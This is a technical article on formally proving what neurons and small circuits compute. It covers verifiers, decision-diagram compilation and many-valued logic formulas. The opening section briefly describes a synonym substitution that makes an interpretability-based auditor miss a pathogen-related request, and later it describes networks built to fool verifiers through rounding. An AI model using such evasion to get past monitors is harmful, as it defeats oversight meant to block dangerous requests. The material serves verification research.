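# Proving what single neurons and small groups of artificial neurons compute

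## What it means to prove something about a neuron

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside these units until the network produces useful outputs, but nobody writes down what any single neuron is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out afterwards. Its results are usually claims about what neurons do, such as that one neuron detects curves or that a group of neurons compares two numbers. The evidence for these claims is mostly examples. A proof would show that a claim holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

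People want proofs about neurons because interpretations based on examples have misled them before. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Such errors matter more when somebody relies on an interpretation for safety. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an auditor who reads a language model's internal features to decide whether to block a request. For one sentence, the strongest features concern cultivating a pathogen. After a small substitution of synonyms, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request pass. Testing a finite set of sentences can easily miss a case like this.

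### Neurons, circuits and transformers

A neuron receives numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function $\varphi$:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for $\varphi$ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and a stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats the network as a graph in which every node performs one simple operation. On this view, a trained network is a long but completely known arithmetic expression, which is why we can prove things about it.

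Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running store the residual stream, because each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. If $H$ holds the vectors of all tokens, one block of the model computes

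$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H'' = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H').$$

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens. For token $i$, a head adds $W_O\sum_j A_{ij}W_V x_j$, where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and where it writes the copy, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. These shares depend on the text, so the weights in the sum change with the input. The MLP block, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately.

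In many current models, those neurons don't follow the formula above. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the design used in Llama and OLMo, where a neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Most proofs so far are about the simpler neurons that do follow the formula.

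A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of some behaviour. To test the proposal, they have to choose how to treat everything outside the circuit. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces activations with chosen values to see which components drive the output. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from the same phrase about Italy. The components whose replacement changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome" carry the difference between the two prompts. They need not carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the full network, within a stated tolerance, on a stated domain.

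### The four parts of a provable claim

Albarghouthi writes a property as a condition on the input, a computation, and a condition on the result. In one toy example, the property is that $x + 1 \le 1$ whenever $x \le 0.1$. It holds for every $x \le 0$ but fails for $0 < x \le 0.1$, so a tester who tried only negative numbers would see no failures even though the property is false. The value $x = 0.1$ is a counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the property fails.

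Any claim precise enough to prove has four parts. The object is what the claim is about, which can be one neuron, a circuit, or a modified copy of either. The domain is the set of inputs over which the claim must hold. The specification is what must be true for those inputs, and the tolerance is the amount of error allowed.

A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ looks like a logical AND, but whether it is one depends on all four parts.

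| Part changed | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | If each input is exactly 0 or 1, the output equals $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | True: the four cases give 0, 0, 0 and 1 |
| Domain | The same, but each input may lie up to 0.1 away from 0 or 1 | False: inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.8 |
| Domain and tolerance | The same wider domain, with errors up to 0.2 allowed | True: 0.2 is the worst error |
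| Domain and specification | For all inputs between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds the smaller input | True: neither input can add more than 1, and the bias takes 1 away |
| Object | The starting claim, for an original neuron whose third input (also 0 or 1, weight 0.05) the analyst had deleted | False: inputs of 1, 0 and 1 give 0.05 |

The last row describes the common situation in work on language models. Ladner and Althoff point out that most published interpretations describe a second network, trained to imitate part of the model with fewer units active at a time. They add that a proof about the second network establishes little about the model until someone bounds the difference between the two. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes encoding a neural circuit directly for a solver from checking an external symbolic description of it.

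Choosing the domain is awkward for text because sentences do not vary continuously. For each token, Ladner and Althoff include the vectors of all its synonyms and the points between them. This set covers every combination of synonyms without listing them, but it also contains points that do not correspond to any sentence. A claim can therefore fail at those points even if it holds for all the real text in the set.

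The specification is often the hardest part to supply. In 1949 Alan Turing could prove that a small program computes factorials because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi notes that no such definition exists for recognising a cat, and that verification therefore has to settle for narrower properties. For neurons and circuits these are mainly:

- Range: the output stays between two bounds. The example neuron stays between 0 and 1 if its inputs do.
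- Monotonicity: raising an input never lowers the output. This holds for the example because both weights are positive and ReLU never decreases.
- Equivalence to a formula, as with AND in the table, or to another network.
- Invariance: some change to the input leaves the output alone. Moving 0.1 from $x_1$ to $x_2$ does nothing to the example neuron.
- Necessity: removing a component breaks the behaviour. Without $x_1$ the neuron never fires on inputs of 0 and 1.

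Tolerance can rescue a claim or empty it. A unit that always outputs 0.5 "computes AND" on zeros and ones to within 0.5. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put all four parts into one line when they define a circuit that is robust to changes of input:

$$\text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\|_p \le \delta.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ($\overline{C}$) patched to the fixed values $\alpha$, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the domain, and $\delta$ is how far the circuit's output may be from the full network's, measured by a chosen distance $\|\cdot\|_p$. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the smallest $\delta$ that holds over the whole domain, and a proof gives an upper bound.

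### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes an object, a domain and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two standard properties of verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and never report a false violation.

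Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for bad inputs and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, since a true property has no counterexamples to find. The second program is essentially ordinary testing, and it is unsound because it can miss a counterexample.

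Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they replace exact values with bounds. Suppose a verifier has to show that the example neuron's output never exceeds $x_1$ when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If it tracks only ranges, it finds that the output and $x_1$ each lie between 0 and 1, but not how they are related. It therefore cannot rule out an output of 1 when $x_1$ is 0, and returns "unknown" even though the claim is true. For safety purposes, this is better than certifying a false claim. *FAME* (2026) describes the same "don't know" state in verifiers that check explanations of a network's decisions.

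Proofs are hard to check, unlike counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network on them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports rules that reflect this difference. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce the input that caused it. A faulty proof can therefore go undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that programming errors can make a verifier unsound even when its method is sound in theory.

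Szász and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a proof about a network's formula does not automatically hold for the running program. Verifiers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. In standard double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, whereas $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences in the order and precision of operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A gap this wide arises only when an adversary designs the network to create it.

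### What a neuron computes and what it means

A neuron's "function" can refer to what it computes from its inputs or to what it means or does inside the network. The weights, bias and activation function specify the computation exactly. A proof becomes useful when somebody wants to replace that formula with a shorter description, such as "AND". For the second sense, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what makes a component activate from what happens downstream when it does, and they prefer explanations that cover both.

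Suppose the example neuron is in a fire alarm, where $x_1$ stands for smoke and $x_2$ for heat. An identical neuron in a cash machine might combine a valid card with a correct PIN. The same proof shows that both neurons compute AND, and it involves nothing about fires or money. To prove that the first neuron detects fire, one would also have to show that $x_1$ tracks smoke. That is a claim about the earlier layers and the world outside the network, and it raises the same problem as defining a cat.

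Examples are weak evidence for meaning. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's internal space. They gave the direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the inputs came from. Some neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition (the storage of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping patterns of activation). The formula of a polysemantic neuron is as exact as any other neuron's, but it doesn't correspond to a single concept.

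Downstream effects are easier to define precisely, because a researcher can state them as the result of an ablation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* examines whether a behaviour needs each connection in a circuit, under a specified way of removing it. The answer still depends on what else stays in place. Hadad and colleagues construct a toy network of six components whose outputs combine by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The whole network returns $x_2$. So does a circuit of three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, since the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of the three makes the circuit fail, so each looks necessary, but the circuit still returns $x_2$ after removing both copies of $x_1$ together.

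### From threshold logic to trained weights

The idea that a logical formula can describe a neuron predates trained networks. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. They assumed that a cell fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, and that the wiring never changes. A cell that needs at least two active excitatory synapses computes AND if each of two inputs has one such synapse on it, and OR if each has two. If one input excites the cell through two synapses and the other inhibits it, the cell computes "the first and not the second".

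McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas of this sort describe every net without loops, and that every such formula has a net that computes it. These formulas don't include NOT on its own, because a cell that receives no excitation stays silent, so a formula must be false when all its inputs are false. The bias in a modern neuron removes that restriction. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ computes NOT by turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

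McCulloch and Pitts also used the method to design a net. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while a longer touch feels only cold. They wrote a formula for each sensation in terms of the activity of heat and cold receptors at successive moments, then assembled the net from the formulas piece by piece, so it was correct by construction.

From Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 onwards, weights were learned from examples, so a trained neuron comes with numerical weights but no formula for what it computes. Anyone who wants a formula has to recover it. The neuron's behaviour alone will not settle which mechanism is at work, because, as McCulloch and Pitts noted, indefinitely many different nets realise any given formula. When they replaced a net that learns with an equivalent net of fixed wiring, they added that "neither of us conceives the formal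 equivalence to be a factual explanation".

The other change is that activations became continuous. A unit with $n$ inputs of 0 or 1 has a truth table of $2^n$ rows, so a formula for it always exists, though it may be long. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) makes the same point about any classifier whose inputs take finitely many values, even one that uses probabilities internally. Numerical inputs sometimes reduce to that case. A decision tree that tests a person's age only at 18 and 40 treats everyone between those ages alike, so three intervals are enough. An active ReLU neuron has no such intervals of constant output, because its output changes with even the slightest change in any input whose weight is not zero. Describing it in logic requires either a cut-off above which a number counts as "true" or a logic that includes arithmetic.

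## Translating one neuron into an exact logical formula

A cut-off is the simpler way to turn a neuron's numbers into logic. A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 (it "fires") when its weighted sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If its inputs are also 0 or 1, the neuron has a truth table, but the table for a neuron that reads a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{256}$ rows. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiled trained neurons of this size into logic without listing the rows.

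### A neuron with three inputs

Their small example has inputs A, B and C and fires when

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52.$$

With three inputs we can still check every row:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
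| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

When C is 0, either A or B is enough to make the neuron fire. When C is 1, it takes both. Writing ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the neuron computes

$$[\neg C \wedge (A \vee B)] \vee [C \wedge A \wedge B].$$

The formula and the neuron agree on all eight rows, which proves that they are exactly equivalent. More simply, the neuron fires when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. The precise weights hardly matter here. The closest sums on either side of the threshold are 0.10 and 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same formula. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 also give the same formula.

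Some neurons without a cut-off also allow this treatment. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) proposes testing whether a neuron's output takes at most two different values when each input is 0 or 1. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ passes because it outputs only 0 or 1, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ fails because it can also output 2.

We can get a formula from any truth table by writing an AND for each row with output 1 and joining the ANDs with OR. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) points out that this shows a function can be realised, but not whether the result is efficient. In the example, the formula has four ANDs of three letters each. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, we need a representation that avoids going through the rows.

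### Compiling a neuron into a decision diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flowchart for a true-or-false function. Each node is labeled with one input and has two outgoing arrows, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The inputs appear in the same order on every path, and each path ends at one of two end points, 0 or 1. Different paths can lead into the same node, so the diagram can be much smaller than the truth table.

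Take the example with the simpler weights, so that it fires when $A + B - C \ge 1$, and read the inputs in the order A, B, C. Once A has a value, what remains is a smaller neuron with the same weights for B and C but a new threshold. If A is 1, the remaining condition is $B - C \ge 0$. If A is 0, it is $B - C \ge 1$. Setting B as well leaves four cases:

- A = 1 and B = 1 leave $-C \ge -1$, which is always true.
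- A = 1 and B = 0 leave $-C \ge 0$.
- A = 0 and B = 1 also leave $-C \ge 0$.
- A = 0 and B = 0 leave $-C \ge 1$, which is never true.

The two mixed cases leave the same neuron, so they share a node. The finished diagram has four nodes (one for A, two for B and one for C), while a full tree would have seven.

For any neuron with integer weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and threshold $T$, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues does the same thing with a table:

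1. Fix an order for the inputs. Make one row for each input and one column for each threshold that could still remain. The cell $(i, t)$ stands for the smaller neuron in which input $i$ comes next and the rest of the sum must reach $t$.
2. From each cell, draw the 0-arrow to $(i+1, t)$ and the 1-arrow to $(i+1, t - w_i)$.
3. After the last input there is nothing left to add, so a remaining threshold of 0 or less means "true" and a positive one means "false".
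4. Start at $(1, T)$, keep only the cells that the arrows reach, and merge duplicates.

Let $W$ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The remaining threshold always lies between $-W$ and $W$, so the table has about $2W$ columns, and the diagram's size and the running time are both $O(nW)$. In the example, $W$ is 4 and $nW$ is 12.

With arbitrary real weights, every path might leave a different threshold, so the table no longer works. Chan and Darwiche published an algorithm in 2003 that handles this case by merging thresholds whose difference doesn't affect the output. It produces at most $O(2^{n/2})$ nodes in $O(n2^{n/2})$ time. After $i$ inputs there are at most $2^i$ thresholds to tell apart. The other $n-i$ inputs can produce at most $2^{n-i}$ different sums, and two thresholds in the same gap between neighbouring sums are interchangeable. The limit on nodes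 per level therefore peaks about halfway down, which is why the exponent is $n/2$ instead of $n$. For 256 inputs the bound is still about $3 \times 10^{38}$ nodes.

Much better bounds for the general case are unlikely, because compiling a neuron is NP-hard. An algorithm that compiled every neuron quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Take a neuron with integer weights and threshold $T$, and add one more input with weight 1. The extra input can affect the output only if some choice of the others adds up to exactly $T-1$. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, and a compiled diagram would let us answer it quickly. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. This is consistent with the $O(nW)$ bound, since one more digit in the weights multiplies $W$ by ten.

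*Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) notes that each function has one standard diagram for a fixed order of inputs. The weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 therefore lead to the same diagram as the weights 1, 1 and −1, and comparing diagrams can prove that two neurons compute the same function.

### Results on handwritten digits

Trained weights are not integers, so Shi and colleagues multiply them by a constant and drop the remaining decimals. Multiplying the example by 10 gives weights of 11, 9 and −10 and a threshold of 5, and all eight outputs stay the same. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first gives weights of 1, 0 and −1 and a threshold of 0, so the neuron wrongly fires when every input is 0. In general, the compiled formula is exact only for the rounded neuron.

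In their 2020 experiments, they trained a single neuron with 256 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using ten different random seeds. Accuracy on test images was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. This fits the bound, since $nW$ is at most about 660,000 when the largest parameter is 10, and at most about 6.6 billion when it is 100,000. The accuracy figures suggest that rounding does little harm in practice, but they don't establish that the rounded and original neurons agree on every image.

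The same approach extends to a network if every neuron has a step activation, because the output of one formula can be the input of the next. But the combined formula loses the convenient properties of its parts, so Shi and colleagues compiled it again into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a more general diagram that branches on whole formulas instead of single inputs. Their network for classifying zeros and ones had two layers of filters and one final neuron, and was 98.74% accurate. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

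No rounding was necessary for this network. Its filters take nine and four inputs and its final neuron takes a 3-by-3 grid, few enough for the exact algorithm, which could not handle a neuron with 256 inputs. However, the researchers did change the network after training by replacing its neurons' smooth activation function with a step function. When a later group repeated the procedure on a similar network, this replacement lowered accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%.

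### Questions that become cheap after compilation

Compilation is expensive, but a compiled formula makes many later questions easy, including some that are hard to answer from the weights.

One question is whether an input ever matters. In the digit network, many pixels along the right and bottom edges never affect the output because no filter covers them. Shi and colleagues also found a block of unused pixels nearer the middle. One filter covers these pixels, but the final output does not depend on that filter. Nobody could have seen this from the wiring alone, and testing the network on images could only have made it plausible.

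Another property is monotonicity, which here includes inputs that can only lower the output. Most pixels in the digit network had this property. For a single neuron, the sign of the weight is enough to show it, but in a network one pixel can affect the output through several paths with opposite signs.

A third question is how many inputs must change before the output flips. We can find this by working backwards through the diagram. Suppose A and B are 1 and C is 0, so the example neuron fires. For each node, write down the fewest changes that would lead from there to the end point 0:

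- At the node for C, one change is enough.
- At the node for B that follows A = 0, one change is enough as well, since switching B off leads straight to 0.
- At the node for B that follows A = 1, it takes two, because after switching B off we still have to switch C on.
- At the node for A, keeping A costs two changes in total, and switching it off costs one plus one.

The answer is two. The method visits each node once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. A single neuron also has a shortcut, which is to change the most influential inputs first, but a network does not.

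Shi and colleagues used this distance to compare two networks that separate ones from twos. The networks had the same design but different random seeds, and their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all $2^{256}$ possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to flip the first network's answer and 3.62 to flip the second's. These averages require exact counting, so no test set could produce them. But almost all of those images look like noise, and Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, argue that the average over all of them has little practical meaning. On the test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, which gives the same ranking but a much smaller gap.

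A compiled formula can also give the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a decision. For one image of a zero, three white pixels were enough to make the network classify it as "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a one, and the network still output "zero".

### Compilers since 2020

The order of the inputs can greatly affect the size of a diagram, and $n$ inputs have $n!$ possible orders. Tang and colleagues avoid searching through them. Their algorithm builds the diagram from the top, at each level choosing the input that best separates the cases where the neuron fires from those where it doesn't, and then merging nodes with similar proportions of the two. The size is at most

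$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\rho^4}\ln\frac{1}{\rho}\right),$$

where the margin $\rho$ measures how far the weighted sum stays from the threshold, relative to the total size of the weights. A neuron that never comes close to its threshold gets a small diagram. The algorithm has to go through all $2^n$ settings of the inputs, so it suits neurons with few inputs. On ten digit networks it produced circuits of 1,595 to 4,963 logic gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for the exact method that Shi and colleagues used, even after trying 100 random orders for the older method.

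*Factor Rank* (2026) studies a different target format, tree decision diagrams, which arrange the inputs in a tree instead of a line and still have a standard form for each function. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) uses compilation to compute Shap scores, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs.

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) skips compilation. It builds the neurons' conditions directly into a logic solver and produces proofs that a separate program can check. Solvers can generally handle larger networks than compilation can when there is only one question to answer, but compilation is more attractive for repeated questions or for counting.

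### Neurons with continuous outputs

A cut-off discards how strongly a neuron responds. To keep that information, we need a logic in which statements can be partly true. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range over all numbers from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are

$$\neg x = 1 - x, \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1, x + y), \qquad x \odot y = \max(0, x + y - 1).$$

On values of exactly 0 and 1, these are the ordinary NOT, OR and AND. Suppose a neuron clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1, using the activation function $\sigma(t) = \min(1, \max(0, t))$, and computes $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ never exceeds 1, so the upper limit has no effect and the output is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is the definition of $x_1 \odot x_2$.

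For such inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes Łukasiewicz AND exactly over the whole range, with no error tolerance. Its output of 0.8 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 was an error for ordinary AND, but it is correct in Łukasiewicz logic.

This works for every clipped neuron with integer weights. McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic describe precisely the continuous functions from $[0,1]^n$ to $[0,1]$ that consist of linear pieces with integer coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, turn the theorem into an algorithm for networks. For a single neuron it relies on an older lemma that removes one unit of weight at a time. Let $x$ be an input with a positive weight, and let $g$ be the neuron's sum after lowering that weight by 1. The original sum is then $g + x$, and the lemma states that

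$$\sigma(g + x) = (\sigma(g) \oplus x) \odot \sigma(g + 1).$$

There are four cases to check:

| Value of $g$ | Right-hand side | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| $g \le -1$ | $(0 \oplus x) \odot 0 = 0$ | 0, because $g + x \le 0$ |
| $-1 < g \le 0$ | $x \odot (g+1) = \max(0, g+x)$ | $\max(0, g+x)$, because $g+x \le 1$ |
| $0 < g < 1$ | $(g \oplus x) \odot 1 = \min(1, g+x)$ | $\min(1, g+x)$, because $g+x > 0$ |
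| $g \ge 1$ | $(1 \oplus x) \odot 1 = 1$ | 1, because $g + x \ge 1$ |

Repeating the step removes all positive weights. The identity $\sigma(t) = 1 - \sigma(1-t)$ deals with negative ones by reversing their signs.

Apart from the names of the inputs, the worked example of Zhang and Bölcskei is $\sigma(A + B - C - 1)$, which has the weights and bias of the simplified neuron above. Removing A gives

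$$(\sigma(B - C - 1) \oplus A) \odot \sigma(B - C).$$

The sum $B - C - 1$ is never positive, so this reduces to $A \odot \sigma(B - C)$. Removing B in the same way turns $\sigma(B - C)$ into $B \odot \neg C$, and the whole neuron is $A \odot B \odot \neg C$. With a step activation, the same weights and bias meant "at least two of A, B and ¬C". The difference arises when the sum is exactly 0, where the step neuron outputs 1 and the clipped neuron outputs 0. The bias decides which formula the clipped neuron computes:

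| Neuron | Formula | On inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(A + B - C - 1)$ | $A \odot B \odot \neg C$ | all of A, B and ¬C are true |
| $\sigma(A + B - C)$ | $(A \oplus (B \odot \neg C)) \odot (B \oplus \neg C)$ | at least two of them are true |
| $\sigma(A + B - C + 1)$ | $A \oplus B \oplus \neg C$ | at least one of them is true |

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks in which each neuron has only weights of −1, 0 or 1 and corresponds to a simple formula of this kind. One can therefore read off the whole network's formula layer by layer.

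An ordinary ReLU neuron can output more than 1, but truth values cannot exceed 1. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore split the neuron into several clipped neurons. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ equals $\sigma(2x) + \sigma(2x - 1)$, and these two terms have the formulas $x \oplus x$ and $x \odot x$. The next layer then takes two inputs in place of the original one.

Weights that are not integers need a richer logic. Adding division by whole numbers is enough for fractions, and adding multiplication by any constant between 0 and 1 is enough for arbitrary real weights. With the latter, $\sigma(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}x_1 - 2x_2)$ becomes $(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}x_1) \odot \neg(x_2 \oplus x_2)$.

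*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) removes the restriction that activations must lie between 0 and 1. It shows that ordinary ReLU networks with fractional weights have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka Logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. The correspondence depends on rescaling. If all values in the network lie between $-k$ and $k$, the formula represents a value $v$ by the truth value $(k+v)/2k$, so 0 becomes one half. The formula then computes ReLU by subtracting one half from the truth value, stopping at 0, and adding one half again.

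The scaling can squeeze activations into a very narrow range of truth values. One of their constructions, for a logic that also allows multiplying truth values, would set $k$ to at least 16,384 for the neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and inputs between −1 and 1. An activation of 1 would then become a truth value of about 0.50003. The translation is still exact, but it no longer means much to describe such values as "true" or "false".

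### Why an exact formula can be unreadable

The most obvious problem is the length of the formula. Each use of the lemma replaces one neuron with two smaller ones and a letter, so if the absolute values of the integer weights add up to $m$, the formula can contain up to $2^m - 1$ letters. For $A + B - C - 1$ this allows seven letters, and the result has three. For a clipped neuron with the original weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and bias of −0.52, the method for fractions produces 100 neurons with weights of 115, 95 and −105, and the limit for each is $2^{315} - 1$ letters. Simplification may shorten the formulas a great deal, but there is no guarantee that they will be short enough for a person to read. The logic with real constants needs only five removals and at most 31 letters, but its formula contains the weights themselves, so it is hardly easier to interpret than the neuron.

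The length of the formula also depends on the network's layout. Zhang and Bölcskei studied a zigzag function that a deep network computes by applying the same small block $s$ times. The formula from the deep network has $4^s$ letters, while the length of the formula from an equivalent network with one hidden layer grows doubly exponentially in $s$. In other tests, they generated random formulas, built deep networks from them, and recovered formulas of almost the same length. This is encouraging, but those networks had short formulas because they were built from them, and a trained network may not have one.

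The same neuron can be translated into more than one formula. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) notes that removing the variables in a different order changes the formula but not the function it represents. Zhang and Bölcskei's *Cellular Automata, Many-Valued Logic, and Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary logic, where many formulas have the same truth table.

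How readable a function is also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Consider a neuron that fires when at least 128 of its 256 inputs are on. That description is short because English has words for counting. The decision diagram for the same neuron needs 16,512 nodes, and an OR of ANDs needs a separate term for every set of 128 inputs, or about $6 \times 10^{75}$ terms. A trained neuron's weights are usually all different, so a phrase about counting doesn't describe what it computes.

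Another difficulty is that the many-valued operations don't behave like the words we use for them. In Łukasiewicz logic, "x and x" is not the same as "x". If ten statements each have a truth value of 0.9, joining them with ⊙ gives 0. Heiman and colleagues argue that explanations need a logic that people find easy to process, and call it "debatable" whether fuzzy logic qualifies. This problem also occurs outside fuzzy logic. Darwiche acknowledges that the complete logical reason for a single decision by a classifier can be too complex for a person to interpret.

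Finally, as with the fire alarm and the cash machine, the formula doesn't specify what its letters stand for. In the first layer they might stand for pixels, but in later layers they stand for the activations of other neurons. Replacing those letters with the neurons' formulas makes the expression longer. If the letters are kept, someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to.

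## Connecting a neuron's formula to a human concept

Proving that a neuron in an image classifier detects dogs would require a function that takes any grid of pixels and returns 1 if it shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has written such a function, and although people can recognise dogs, we only have their judgements for images they have looked at. Text has the same problem. A function can easily check whether a sentence contains the word "dog", but the concept also covers "poodle" and excludes "hot dog".

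To make claims that go beyond a set of labelled examples, researchers need a substitute for the concept's missing definition. What they can guarantee depends on which substitute they choose.

### Using another model as the definition

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) treats visual concepts as the basic units for stating requirements on vision networks. Such requirements need a way to measure whether an image contains a concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, for this. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a vector, and the angle between two vectors indicates how well they match. The strength of "metallic" in an image is how well the image's vector matches the average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic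 object".

This lets us write specifications like "whenever the classifier outputs 'truck', the image matches 'wheels' better than 'ears'". To avoid analysing all of CLIP, Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's. The classifier's last layer was also linear, so each specification became a set of linear inequalities, which a solver could check within seconds.

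The proofs are sound only if one accepts CLIP's scores and the fitted map as the meaning of "wheels". The map makes mistakes. CLIP correctly identified a plane in one photograph, but the vector the map produced from the classifier's activations matched "ship".

The domain also needs a substitute, because most grids of pixels look like noise and, as Mangal and colleagues note, nobody knows how to describe the realistic ones mathematically. They instead took the classifier's internal vectors for a set of real images, recorded the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and used every point within those limits as the domain. Like the sets of synonyms used for text, this domain includes many points that no real input produces.

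### Formulas over labelled concepts

Another substitute is a dataset in which people have marked where each concept occurs. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for the logical formula over such labels that best matches a neuron. They counted a neuron as firing where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of places where the neuron fires and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

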